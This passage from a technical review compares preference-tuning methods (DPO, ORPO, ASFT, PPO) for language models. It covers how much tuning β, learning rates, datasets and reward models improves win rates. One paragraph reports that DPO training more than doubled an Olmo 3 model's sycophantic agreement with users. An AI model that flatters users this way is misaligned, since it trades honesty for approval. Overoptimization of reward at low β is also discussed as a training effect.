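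If that's right, the gap should disappear when the task is so easy that the model has ample capacity, or so hard that neither kind of loss works well. The results fit this reasonably well. On summarization, models trained with every loss function except ASFT won more than 90% of comparisons. On UltraFeedback with the 3-billion-parameter Llama, where the best score was only 11.43, the pairwise advantage was 0.49 points. On math it was about 0.8 points for the smaller Qwen model and 1.5 for the larger one. A toy experiment with tiny networks showed the same pattern, with a clear gap only at intermediate capacity. But Gorbatovski and colleagues proposed the explanation to fit the results on real models, and "intermediate difficulty" is hard to define before seeing the scores.

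For estimating headroom, the loss function someone starts with matters more than the explanation. Someone using ASFT could gain 7.4 points by changing the loss function, but someone using DPO, as most people do at first, could gain only 1.4. On the smaller Llama with UltraFeedback, and on both Qwen models, DPO had the highest peak of the eight loss functions, so switching would have gained nothing.

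### What tuning β gained

ORPO and ASFT originally had no $\beta$, which is equivalent to fixing it at 1. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one, then compared the best recipe at $\beta=1$, with its learning rate already tuned, with the best recipe at any $\beta$. This gives a fairly clean default gap for a single setting:

| Task and model | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Llama 3B (win rate) | +7.0 | +43.4 |
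| UltraFeedback, Llama 8B (AlpacaEval 2) | +3.46 | +8.27 |

On the larger Llama, ASFT's score at $\beta=1$ is about 12.5 (its peak minus the gain from tuning $\beta$), only 2.3 points above the SFT model. Nearly four fifths of ASFT's total improvement therefore came from tuning $\beta$, which the original version didn't have. A comparison of tuned DPO with ASFT as published would have shown a difference of 14 points, more than half of it due to $\beta$.

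ORPO's gain is less reliable than it looks. Its score at $\beta=1$ works out at 24.79, above the 24.38 average of its second- and third-best recipes. The recipe at $\beta=1$ was in the grid, so if both figures come from the same runs, it must have been the second best. The whole gain of 3.46 points therefore depends on one recipe. The standard error of these win rates is roughly 0.8 points, so luck with the test prompts probably doesn't explain all of the gain, but a lucky training run could explain a good part. ASFT's gain doesn't depend on any single run, because its three best recipes all scored far above 12.5.

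### How close the runners-up are

An expert who had run this grid would already use its best recipe, so automated tuning could only gain by finding a better one outside the grid. The drop in score from the best recipe to the runners-up gives a rough idea of how large that gain could be, because it shows how fast scores change among good recipes. It also shows how much someone would lose by stopping the search slightly too early.

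That drop is about 1 point for DPO and SimPO, and similar for most of the other loss functions. ORPO on the larger model is the exception, for the reason just given. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the drop ranges from 0.1 to 1.1 points. A researcher who tuned DPO with moderate care would probably have come within a point or two of the best recipe in this grid.

The grid has limits, though. On the larger Llama, DPO and IPO both did best at the highest learning rate tried, 1 × 10⁻⁶. Gorbatovski and colleagues skipped the lowest rate for these two methods because scores had consistently fallen as the rate dropped from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷. This was a sensible way to save runs, but the same trend means that scores were still rising at the top of the range, and the grid included no higher rates. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest rate, as did six of the eight methods on Mistral.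 SimPO was tested at only one learning rate on the larger Llama.

The damage may be small, because $\beta$ can partly make up for an imperfect learning rate. Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted quality against the learning rate divided by $\beta$ and found that each method's curve looked much the same on both Llama models, apart from minor shifts. This fits the ridge expected for preference tuning. The published results don't show whether quality is nearly constant along that ridge, but if it is, a higher learning rate with a higher $\beta$ would score about the same as the recipe they found.

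### Settings that don't transfer

The best DPO recipe changed a lot from one task to another:

| Task and model | Best β | Best learning rate | Learning rate ÷ β |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Llama 8B | 0.003 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3B | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B | 0.005 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Summarization, Llama 3B | 0.05 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
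| Math, Qwen 14B | 0.05 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Math, Qwen 7B | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The best $\beta$ varies by a factor of 33 and the ratio by a factor of 67, but among the three UltraFeedback recipes they vary only by factors of about 3 and 6. So the dataset seems to matter more than the model, although we can't separate their effects properly with two Qwen models and no Llama on math.

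The common default of $\beta=0.1$ would have been right for one of the six cases and too high by a factor of 10 to 33 on UltraFeedback. The default gap for DPO could therefore be large even where the headroom is small. Some of the benefit of tuning comes from repeating it for each new task, which people sometimes skip but an automated search would not.

### Why quality peaks in β

On the larger Llama, the best $\beta$ for every loss function lay inside the range tried. At high values the policy barely improves on the SFT model, and at low values it overoptimizes the implicit reward.

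Gao and colleagues measured the shape of the rise and fall in quality for reinforcement learning, with a large reward model in the role of the human judges. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They found that the gain in true quality followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $\log d^* = a/b - 1$, where the gain is $b\,d^*$. Dividing by that maximum removes both constants:

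$$\frac{R(d)}{R(d^*)} = u\,(1-\log u), \qquad u = \frac{d}{d^*}.$$

A policy that has moved 25% too far ($u=1.25$) keeps 97% of the best possible gain, and one that has moved 20% too little ($u=0.8$) keeps 98%. At $u=0.5$ it keeps 85%, but at $u=2$ it keeps only 61%, and at $u\approx2.7$ it keeps none. The flat peak suggests that anyone near it has little left to gain from tuning, but the gain falls much faster when the policy moves too far than when it moves too little.

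The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is large compared with the variation in reward, the KL divergence of that policy is approximately $\mathrm{Var}(r)/(2\beta^2)$, so $d$ is proportional to $1/\beta$. Under this approximation, doubling $\beta$ from its best value loses 15% of the gain and halving it loses 39%, so if the best value is uncertain, it is safer to err on the high side.

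We can use the same curve to estimate how much win rate Gorbatovski and colleagues lost by testing only the values on their grid. For DPO on the larger Llama, the best value was 0.003, and the neighboring values were 0.001 and 0.005. Preference tuning raised the win rate by 16.6 points over the SFT model. If the true optimum lies between 0.003 and 0.005, they lost at most about 0.5 points. If it lies between 0.001 and 0.003, where the ratio between values is larger, they lost at most about 2.6 points.

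These figures are rough because they are based on a curve from a different method and on treating win rates as proportional to reward. They are also based on a fixed learning rate. Retuning the learning rate at every $\beta$, as Gorbatovski and colleagues did, should recover some of what the coarse steps in $\beta$ lose. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues saw quality rise and then fall within a single epoch of DPO when $\beta$ was low, which gives some support for applying the curve to DPO.

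### Robustness and small budgets

The peak is what a method can achieve with plenty of tuning. Ahrabian and colleagues asked what to expect from a method after only a few tuning runs. They compared DPO and SimPO with LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-probability ratio by the answer's length. They trained on one dataset of helpfulness and safety preferences, tested on prompts from another, and scored the answers with a reward model. The experiments took about 86,000 GPU-hours.

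At their best settings, the three methods' average reward scores were within 0.05 of each other, with DPO at about 1.6. The best DPO policy beat the best SimPO policy on 47.5% of prompts. When Ahrabian and colleagues compared the two methods' recipes at the 75th percentile, DPO won on only 44.3%. Many DPO runs never improved on the SFT model, as one would expect with $\beta$ at 0.5, the top of the tested range.

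With few runs, that kind of drop can matter more than the peak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flat method's recipes score anywhere from 55 to 60 with equal probability, while a sharp method's recipes score anywhere from 41 to 61. For scores spread evenly over a range of width $w$ below a top score $b$, the expected best of $k$ random runs is $b - w/(k+1)$:

| Runs | Flat method | Sharp method |
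|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 4 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| 14 | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| 49 | 59.9 | 60.6 |

The sharp method has the higher peak, but the flat one is the better choice for anyone with fewer than 14 runs. Going from 4 runs to 49 gains 3.6 points with the sharp method and 0.9 with the flat one. The value of an automated search therefore depends on which method a team was already using, and a team with a small budget can avoid much of the loss by switching to the flat method, without automation.

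Studies disagree about which real methods are flat. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that methods with a reference model, such as DPO, were generally more stable than those without one. Ahrabian and colleagues found that SimPO, which has no reference model, was more robust than DPO. They may disagree because they searched different ranges. Ahrabian and colleagues tried learning rates up to 2 × 10⁻⁵ and values of $\beta$ at which DPO hardly trains, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues kept learning rates at or below 1 × 10⁻⁶. Robustness depends on both the method and the ranges searched, so a method will look flatter to an expert who already knows which ranges to avoid.

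### What bad settings look like

A wrong coefficient can do worse than waste a run. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, extended DPO to datasets that also record how much better the winner is. Let $\Delta$ again be the amount by which training has widened the gap in log-probability between winner and loser, and let $g$ be the recorded difference in their ratings. Their two main losses on one pair are

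$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Delta - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,g\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ML-RDPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) + \frac{(g-\beta\Delta)^2}{2V}.$$

RDPO asks for a wider gap where the ratings differ more. ML-RDPO adds a penalty whenever the implicit reward gap differs from the rating gap. In both, a smaller coefficient ($\beta_1$ or $V$) means more trust in the ratings. Viano and colleagues tried five values of each on a 7-billion-parameter model called Zephyr, keeping $\beta$ at 0.1 and the learning rate at 1 × 10⁻⁶. These are the AlpacaEval win rates:

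| V (ML-RDPO) | Win rate | β₁ (RDPO) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.43 | 1 | 11.68 |
| 1/10 | 17.68 | 1/10 | 23.38 |
| 1/50 | 19.07 | 1/40 | 17.83 |
| 1/100 | 23.45 | 1/100 | 16.04 |
| 1/200 | 19.59 | 1/125 | 15.17 |

The SFT model scored 15.11. The opponent was probably GPT-4, as in the main experiments. The caption says it was the SFT model, but that model would have scored about 50 against itself. Two of the ten recipes left the model worse than before preference tuning, and at $V=1$ it was much worse. Another recipe, at $\beta_1=1/125$, brought no improvement.

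The spread for $V$ is 21 points, but four of its five values score within 6 points of each other. The fifth accounts for most of the spread, and an expert would abandon it after a single run.

This table suggests more headroom than for DPO. The best $V$ beats the next best by 3.9 points, and the best $\beta_1$ beats the next best by 5.6. But the peak in $V$ looks suspiciously narrow. A parabola through the three values from 1/50 to 1/200 would fall by about 45 points at a factor of ten from the peak, while the score at $V=1/10$ is only 5.8 points lower. The standard errors are around 1.4 points, so the best score is probably somewhat too high by chance, its neighbors somewhat too low, or both. For $\beta_1$ the scores fall steadily, but the neighboring values are a factor of four to ten away from the best one, so the true optimum could easily lie between grid points.

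The best values also changed with the model. On SmolLM2, a family of small models, the best $\beta_1$ at 1.7 billion parameters was 0.005, 20 times smaller than on Zephyr. This was below the smallest value in the Zephyr sweep, at which the method already gained nothing over the SFT model. Viano and colleagues also retuned their baselines for the small models. Tuning on a small model to save money would have been a bad idea here, and for RDPO it would have lost nearly all of the gain.

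Viano and colleagues' comparison with DPO is not a good measure of headroom. For most methods, including DPO, they used $\beta=0.1$ and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶. Gorbatovski and colleagues' best DPO recipe for a Mistral model on UltraFeedback used a twentieth of that $\beta$ and about a third of that learning rate. Viano and colleagues trained on the same dataset, and one of their models was also a Mistral model, so a tuned DPO baseline might well have closed part of the gap.

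### Letting training set β

If the best $\beta$ varies so much, a method that adjusted it during training could make the sweep unnecessary. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) tested several such methods on Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. A reward model compared each policy's answers with those of a DPO policy trained at $\beta=0.05$, so a 50% win rate means no improvement over DPO.

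One of the methods, β-DPO, sets a new coefficient for each batch:

$$\beta_t = \max\Big\{0.001,\; 0.05\,\big[1 + 0.2\,(\bar\Delta_t - m_t)\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\bar\Delta_t$ is the average of $\Delta$ over the pairs selected from the batch, and $m_t$ is its running average. $\beta$ goes up when the policy separates winners and losers more than usual. In Khorasani and colleagues' reproduction, β-DPO won about 25% of comparisons with plain DPO on the smaller model and under 9% on the larger one, where its answers were also more than twice as long.

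The formula suggests one possible reason. $\Delta$ sums log-probabilities over answers that can run to hundreds of tokens, so it can vary by several units. A batch whose average is 5 units below the running average would lower $\beta$ to its minimum of 0.001, a fiftieth of its starting value, and overoptimization is worst when $\beta$ is low. Khorasani and colleagues chose the factor of 0.2 because it scored best of the three they tried. It was also the smallest, and a factor of zero would turn the adaptation off, so the best setting they found was the one closest to plain DPO. They note that they didn't retune every baseline exhaustively, and this result shouldn't count against β-DPO in general. It does show that a rule for adjusting one setting automatically adds new settings, which can also be wrong.

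LogNormal MixDPO, which learns a distribution of $\beta$ during training, scored between 48% and 50% in all four of the paper's comparisons, so it performed about as well as a fixed $\beta$.

Khorasani and colleagues' own method did better. It learns a scale $q(x)$ for each prompt and divides by it inside the loss, so the effective coefficient is $\beta/q(x)$. They confine $q$ to the range from 0.5 to 2 and keep its geometric mean over the training prompts at 1, so the typical $\beta$ stays the same and only its allocation among prompts changes. The loss also includes length normalization and a margin that grows with the recorded strength of the preference. On 800 test prompts with the larger model, this version won 65.3% of comparisons with DPO. With $q$ fixed at 1 it won 56.6%, so the learned scale added 8.8 percentage points. In a direct comparison, the learned scale beat the fixed one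 57.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.0%).

A sweep over a single $\beta$ could not have found this gain, because every recipe in such a sweep uses the same coefficient for all prompts.

However, the gain took much more compute. To learn $q$ for the larger model, Khorasani and colleagues first trained five auxiliary policies for a total of 1,133 updates. The final policy and the DPO baseline each got only 150 updates, about half a pass over the data. The same compute would have been enough for seven more DPO runs, but their search grids don't include DPO's own $\beta$ or learning rate. All the policies also used a single random seed. The comparison between the learned and fixed scales is more informative because both versions share the other settings, but even there only the learned version got the extra compute.

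### PPO

The evidence on PPO settings is older. Ivison and colleagues (2024) started their policies from Tülu 2, which is based on Llama 2, a model family from 2023. Their design is still useful because they scored PPO and DPO policies on 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following, which would show whether a recipe improved chat answers but made something else worse. PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in math and 1.2% in general domains.

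Their coarse pilot search for DPO ended at values that other developers were already using. Developers may already have found good settings, or the search may have missed better ones because it varied values in tenfold steps.

The best $\beta$ for PPO depends on the reward model, so a sweep over $\beta$ with one reward model doesn't measure the headroom for another. Tuning $\beta$ once and then trying several reward models would favor the one that suits that $\beta$.

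Ivison and colleagues also tracked scores as the policy moved further from the reference model. The lowest $\beta$ gave the best AlpacaEval 2 score but worse results on math. No single recipe gives the best score on every benchmark, so adding up the best improvement on each would overstate the headroom for any one policy. An automated search that optimized only for AlpacaEval 2 would choose the lowest $\beta$ and report a gain without recording the loss in math.

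### Spread, default gap and headroom compared

The table lists these results in percentage points of win rate unless marked otherwise. Judges and opponents differ between studies, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. The last column gives the drop from the best recipe to the runners-up where the scores allow it. This drop is a proxy for remaining headroom, and could be too high if the best recipe scored well by chance or too low if the grid missed the optimum.

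| Study | Spread | Default gap | Headroom near the tuned point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 8B, pairwise losses | 1.4 between peaks | 3.5 (ORPO at β = 1) | 1.0 to 1.7; 3.9 for ORPO |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 8B, pointwise losses | 2.4 between peaks | 8.3 (ASFT at β = 1) | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 3B on UltraFeedback | 1.1 between peaks | not reported | 0.1 to 1.1 |
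| Ahrabian and colleagues | under 0.05 reward units between peaks | not reported | not reported; DPO drops fastest |
| Viano and colleagues, V | 21.0 | no established default | 3.9 |
| Viano and colleagues, β₁ | 11.7 | no established default | 5.6 |
| Khorasani and colleagues, Llama 8B, 800 prompts | 56.6 between methods; 19.6 without β-DPO | 15.3 over DPO at inherited settings | 8.8 from a scale for each prompt, outside an ordinary sweep |
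| Ivison and colleagues, PPO against DPO | up to 2.5% in math, 1.2% in general domains | not reported | not reported |

For a team that already tunes DPO on its own data, the most relevant figures are the 1.0 point between the best recipe and the runners-up, the 1.4 points from switching to the best pairwise loss, and the 0.5 to 2.6 points that the grid for $\beta$ might have missed. These gains overlap, so adding them would count some of the improvement twice. A fair guess is that automated tuning would add 1 to 3 points on AlpacaEval 2 for a model that gained 16.6 from preference tuning. Newer losses with untested coefficients, like those of Viano and colleagues, seem to have more to gain from tuning, probably because fewer people have tuned them.

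## Measuring the effect of preference data and reward model

The estimate of 1 to 3 points is for a team that keeps the same preference data. Changing the data can produce a larger gain, but a sweep over existing datasets can't establish the maximum gain.

### Fourteen datasets with one method

Ivison and colleagues measured the effect of the data in their 2024 study. They trained Tülu 2 with DPO on fourteen datasets (counting two labelings of UltraFeedback separately) and averaged the scores over six categories of benchmarks. These are some of the results:

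| Dataset | Who judged the answers | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2024) | visitors to a website | 34,269 | 51.5 |
| none (SFT model) | | | 56.8 |
| SHP-2 | web-forum voters | 500,000 | 56.9 |
| StackExchange | web-forum voters | 500,000 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer | human raters | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF | human raters | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| Nectar | a language model | 180,099 | 59.2 |
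| UltraFeedback, overall scores | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, scores by aspect | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 |

The scores span 9.5 points, but two Chatbot Arena datasets account for about half of that because they made the model much less safe. Without them, the lowest score is 56.2 and the scores span 4.8 points. The model trained on the best dataset scored 4.2 points higher than the SFT model and 1.8 points higher than the model trained on Nectar.

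Most of the gain came from truthfulness, which the best version of UltraFeedback raised by 12.7 points, and instruction following, which it raised by 8.6. Factual knowledge stayed within a point of the SFT model's score for all fourteen preference datasets.

Ivison and colleagues then compared PPO with DPO on five of the datasets, cut to at most 60,908 pairs each. PPO scored higher on all five, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average. The datasets ranked in the same order with both methods, and the best beat the worst by 6.3 points with each, several times the gain from using PPO instead of DPO.

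### Quality and quantity

Three of the datasets appear in both experiments at different sizes, which gives a rough idea of what more data is worth:

| Dataset | Score with 60,908 pairs | Score with all pairs | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.8 (500,000) | 0.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 58.1 (158,530) | 0.2 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 59.2 (180,099) | 0.5 |

If that trend continued, StackExchange would need more than 200 million pairs to match what UltraFeedback achieved with 60,908.

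Better labels helped more than extra pairs. In one version of UltraFeedback, the winner is the answer that GPT-4 gave the higher overall score. In the other, it is the answer with the higher average score across aspects such as helpfulness. Switching to the second version raised the result from 60.3 to 61.0 without requiring new answers. Switching from DPO to PPO gave the same gain on average.

The quality of the answers mattered little. Ivison and colleagues built three subsets of 10,000 prompts, with answers only from strong, middling or weak models. Policies trained on them scored 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively. Policies trained on prompts from a single source scored between 56.7 and 58.9, and each source was the best in at least one category. The full dataset led to a higher score of 61.0, but it is both larger and more varied, so we can't tell how much size and variety each contributed.

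Gorbatovski and colleagues found that scores also level off after a small share of the SFT data. They trained SFT models on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, a collection of 207,865 example conversations, and then ran preference tuning on each. With 5% to 10% of the conversations, most methods reached at least 95% of the score they got with all of them. They didn't vary the amount of preference data, so this result applies only to SFT data. The remaining 5% of the score still matters. For DPO on the larger Llama, it comes to 1.3 points of win rate, about what a team could hope to gain by tuning $\beta$ and the learning rate.

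### What newer datasets added

A sweep that ended with these fourteen datasets would have put UltraFeedback at the ceiling. Within months there was a better one. The developers of Tülu 3, the successor to Tülu 2, mixed prompts from many sources and found that adding pairs with new prompts improved DPO, as they report in *Tulu 3* (2024). Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, compared the resulting dataset, TuluDPO, with four others. They trained two SFT models on each dataset with the same settings and averaged the scores over 14 benchmarks. They also built a dataset of their own, UltraMix, from parts of all five:

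| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| none (SFT model) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| ORPO (a dataset, not the loss function) | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix | 56.04 | 62.05 |

TuluDPO beat UltraFeedback by 2.6 points on Llama and 1.2 on Qwen. A team that already used TuluDPO and considered only the five existing datasets would have estimated that it had nothing left to gain. UltraMix then added 2.1 points on Llama and 2.5 on Qwen without any new preference pairs.

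To build it, Djuhera and colleagues used a language model to label every prompt by task type, difficulty and quality, and a reward model to score both answers. In four of the five datasets, the reward model scored the recorded winner higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. They removed noisy and redundant pairs and kept the more useful task types, which left a dataset 30% smaller than TuluDPO. Filtering on prompt quality alone or reward alone was not enough.

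Some of this gain may not appear with other training settings or benchmarks. Djuhera and colleagues kept the training settings fixed, but the best $\beta$ can differ greatly between datasets, so TuluDPO might have scored higher with its own tuning. They also designed UltraMix after seeing how the five datasets performed on these benchmarks, so part of the improvement may be specific to those benchmarks.

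*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes another open model, reports that generating the answers for the developers' older preference data with better models brought no improvement. A large contrast between winner and loser did help. The developers used two kinds of pairs. In one, a stronger model wrote the winner and a weaker model the loser. In the other, GPT-4.1 picked both from the answers of 23 open models. Each kind improved different benchmarks, and combining them worked better than using either alone. The final dataset had 125,000 pairs of each kind and 10,000 longer conversations. The best amount of data varied between tasks.

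Contrast between winning and losing answers isn't enough by itself, and variety among the models that write the answers seems to matter too. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested datasets in which one model wrote all the winners and another wrote all the losers. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, five such datasets raised the benchmark average by 0.15 to 1.32 points, whereas a full mixture from the older Olmo 2 project raised it by 3.18.

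A benchmark average can also miss a dataset's effects on a model. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO stage more than doubled the rate at which the smaller Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users. Training only on the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 led to a lower rate than training only on the strong-against-weak pairs. A search that chose between these two sets of pairs by average score would not measure this difference.

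### Why a more accurate reward model may not give a better policy

With PPO, developers can also change the reward model. They usually compare reward models by accuracy, meaning how often a model gives the better of two answers the higher score. RewardBench is a standard test of accuracy. Another check is best-of-N sampling, in which the SFT model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one, with no further training.

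Ivison and colleagues trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mix of six datasets, and used each in PPO:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 gain over SFT | Grade-school math after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
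| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The larger UltraFeedback reward model raised the final average by 0.6 points, about 0.4 of which came from grade-school math. The mixed data improved the smaller reward model by 18.8 points on RewardBench, but the policy trained with it scored 0.6 points lower. That drop may be due to chance, since two PPO runs with the same setup scored 62.2 and 61.7. Still, the policy showed no sign of the large improvement that the RewardBench gain would suggest.

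Part of the explanation may be that 7.5 of the 18.8 points the reward model gained came from safety. The SFT model already scored 91.8 on the safety benchmarks, so PPO had little left to gain there.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a more general reason. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a policy can write just two answers, with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, and that it writes the first with probability $p=\sigma(z)$. The average reward then changes with $z$ at the rate

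$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{dz} = p(1-p)(r_1-r_2),$$

and the variance of the reward is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = p(1-p)(r_1-r_2)^2.$$

At $p=0.5$, a reward model that scores the answers 1 and 0 gives a slope of 0.25. One that scores them 0.51 and 0.50 ranks them equally well, but the slope is only 0.0025, so the policy hardly moves.

Multiplying the rewards by 100 would have the same effect on the best policy as dividing $\beta$ by 100, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale. The models can still differ in how far apart they score the answers that the policy tends to write. For example, a reward model might clearly separate good answers from nonsense but give nearly equal scores to all the plausible ones.

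They prove that, for language models in general, the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over prompts. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one. Since the variance depends on which answers a policy produces, the best reward model for one policy can be a poor choice for another.

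To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with RLOO, a relative of PPO that needs less compute, and used a strong reward model in place of human judgment. They compared five ordinary reward models with a perfectly accurate one whose scores they had squeezed together. The most varied of the ordinary models had a variance of 0.63 and ranked about 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. The perfectly accurate model had a variance of only 0.11, and true quality rose considerably more slowly with it.

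After one pass over the data, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, for an average of variance and accuracy. The exact values don't mean much, because they come from a handful of reward models, one of which was built to demonstrate the effect. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs, where true quality leveled off sooner with the less accurate reward models and could eventually fall. In a second experiment, with four public reward models and several policies, training with the highest-variance model raised its own reward the most but not true quality, because the model was inaccurate.

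Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested the link between accuracy and PPO results on a larger scale. In their benchmark, a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results. They then used 17 reward models in PPO, starting from the SFT version of Tülu 3, which scored 54.1 on average:

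| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, trained on similar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tülu, trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Bad reward models gave bad policies, but above a score of about 50 the benchmark was no longer useful for predicting PPO results. Among the nine reward models in the first row, the correlation between benchmark score and policy score is about −0.26. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6 on the benchmark. Two of the nine had the same listed base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs, yet their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3. Since that difference is 0.8 points, most of the 1.2-point range across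 the nine policies could be noise.

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores gave some of the worst policies. They were built on a different model from the policy, and the gap remained when Malik and colleagues lowered $\beta$. Razin and colleagues' result about variance is one possible explanation. An automated search that picked the reward model with the highest benchmark score would have given a result about 5.5 points below the average for the nine in the first row.

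Newer benchmarks still don't reliably predict which reward model will train the best policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between its ranking of reward models and PPO results, against 0.03 and 0.14 for two older benchmarks. A search over reward models therefore still has to train policies to find the best one, and Ivison and colleagues' PPO runs each took about three days.

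### Prompts, and recipes that don't transfer

PPO also needs prompts for the policy to answer during training, which are easy to change because they don't require preference labels. Ivison and colleagues used prompts from the training set of the grade-school math benchmark with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the policy scored 62% on that benchmark. The SFT model scored 46%, and the same method with UltraFeedback prompts scored 58%. The smaller UltraFeedback reward model did worse on any prompts other than those it was trained on.

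They then tried to improve general performance by mixing math and coding prompts into UltraFeedback. The average fell with all four reward models, by 0.3 to 0.7 points. With the best one it fell from 62.8 to 62.4. When they repeated the recipe on Llama 3 with the same settings, the loss was far larger:

| Starting model | SFT | PPO, UltraFeedback prompts | PPO, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 (Llama 2, 13B) | 56.8 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
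| Llama 3 with Tülu 2 data (8B) | 61.3 | 65.8 | 58.9 |

On Llama 3, the mixed prompts lowered the score by 6.9 points and left the model worse than before preference tuning. The reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. This was a single run, and training may have gone wrong for reasons unrelated to the prompts. In either case, the Llama 2 results did not predict the drop.

Djuhera and colleagues saw something similar with Code-Preference-Pairs. It raised a coding score by about 12 points on both of their models, but it also lowered Llama's score on a science-question benchmark from 54.95 to 45.05, while barely changing Qwen's. Repeating a small search for every new model would catch such failures, but the gain counts toward the default gap, because skilled people would also notice the drop and go back to the old recipe.

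### Closed and open-ended choices

Numeric settings such as the learning rate are *closed* choices, because a fine enough sweep can put an upper limit on how much the untested values could improve the result. The choice of dataset is *open-ended*, since people can always make a new one.

We could still try to treat datasets as random draws. If the existing and new datasets all came from the same distribution, each would be equally likely to be the best. The chance that at least one of $m$ new datasets beats all $n$ old ones would then be

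$$P = \frac{m}{n+m}.$$

If datasets were random draws, the fifteenth would have a 1 in 15 chance of beating the first fourteen, and another fourteen would have an even chance of including a new best. The formula puts no limit on the size of the improvement. It probably also understates the chance of one, because TuluDPO and UltraMix were not random draws, and people who build datasets learn from earlier ones.

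Restricting a search to existing pairs makes the recipe space finite but still too large to search exhaustively, since even 1,000 pairs have about $10^{301}$ possible subsets. The choice of subset matters, because UltraMix shows that a good one can beat every complete dataset it came from. A sweep over the proportions of five datasets would be closed, since it involves only a few numbers, but it would miss any gain from choosing individual pairs.

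Reward models fall between closed and open-ended choices, because one can either pick from a published list or train a new one. Malik and colleagues' results suggest that picking among decent reward models built on the right family gains little. But the jump in math from 46% to 62% shows that a larger reward model and suitable prompts can still greatly improve a particular skill, even when the overall average hardly changes.

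### How the gains compare with those from numeric settings

The studies use different benchmarks, so their points aren't interchangeable. A rough way around this is to divide each additional gain by what preference tuning had already gained over the SFT model:

| Change | Gain over SFT before the change | Additional gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further tuning of DPO's numeric settings (estimate from Gorbatovski and colleagues) | 16.6 | 1 to 3 | 6% to 18% |
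| 70B instead of 13B reward model (Ivison and colleagues) | 5.4 | 0.6 | 11% |
| Better labels for UltraFeedback (Ivison and colleagues) | 3.5 | 0.7 | 20% |
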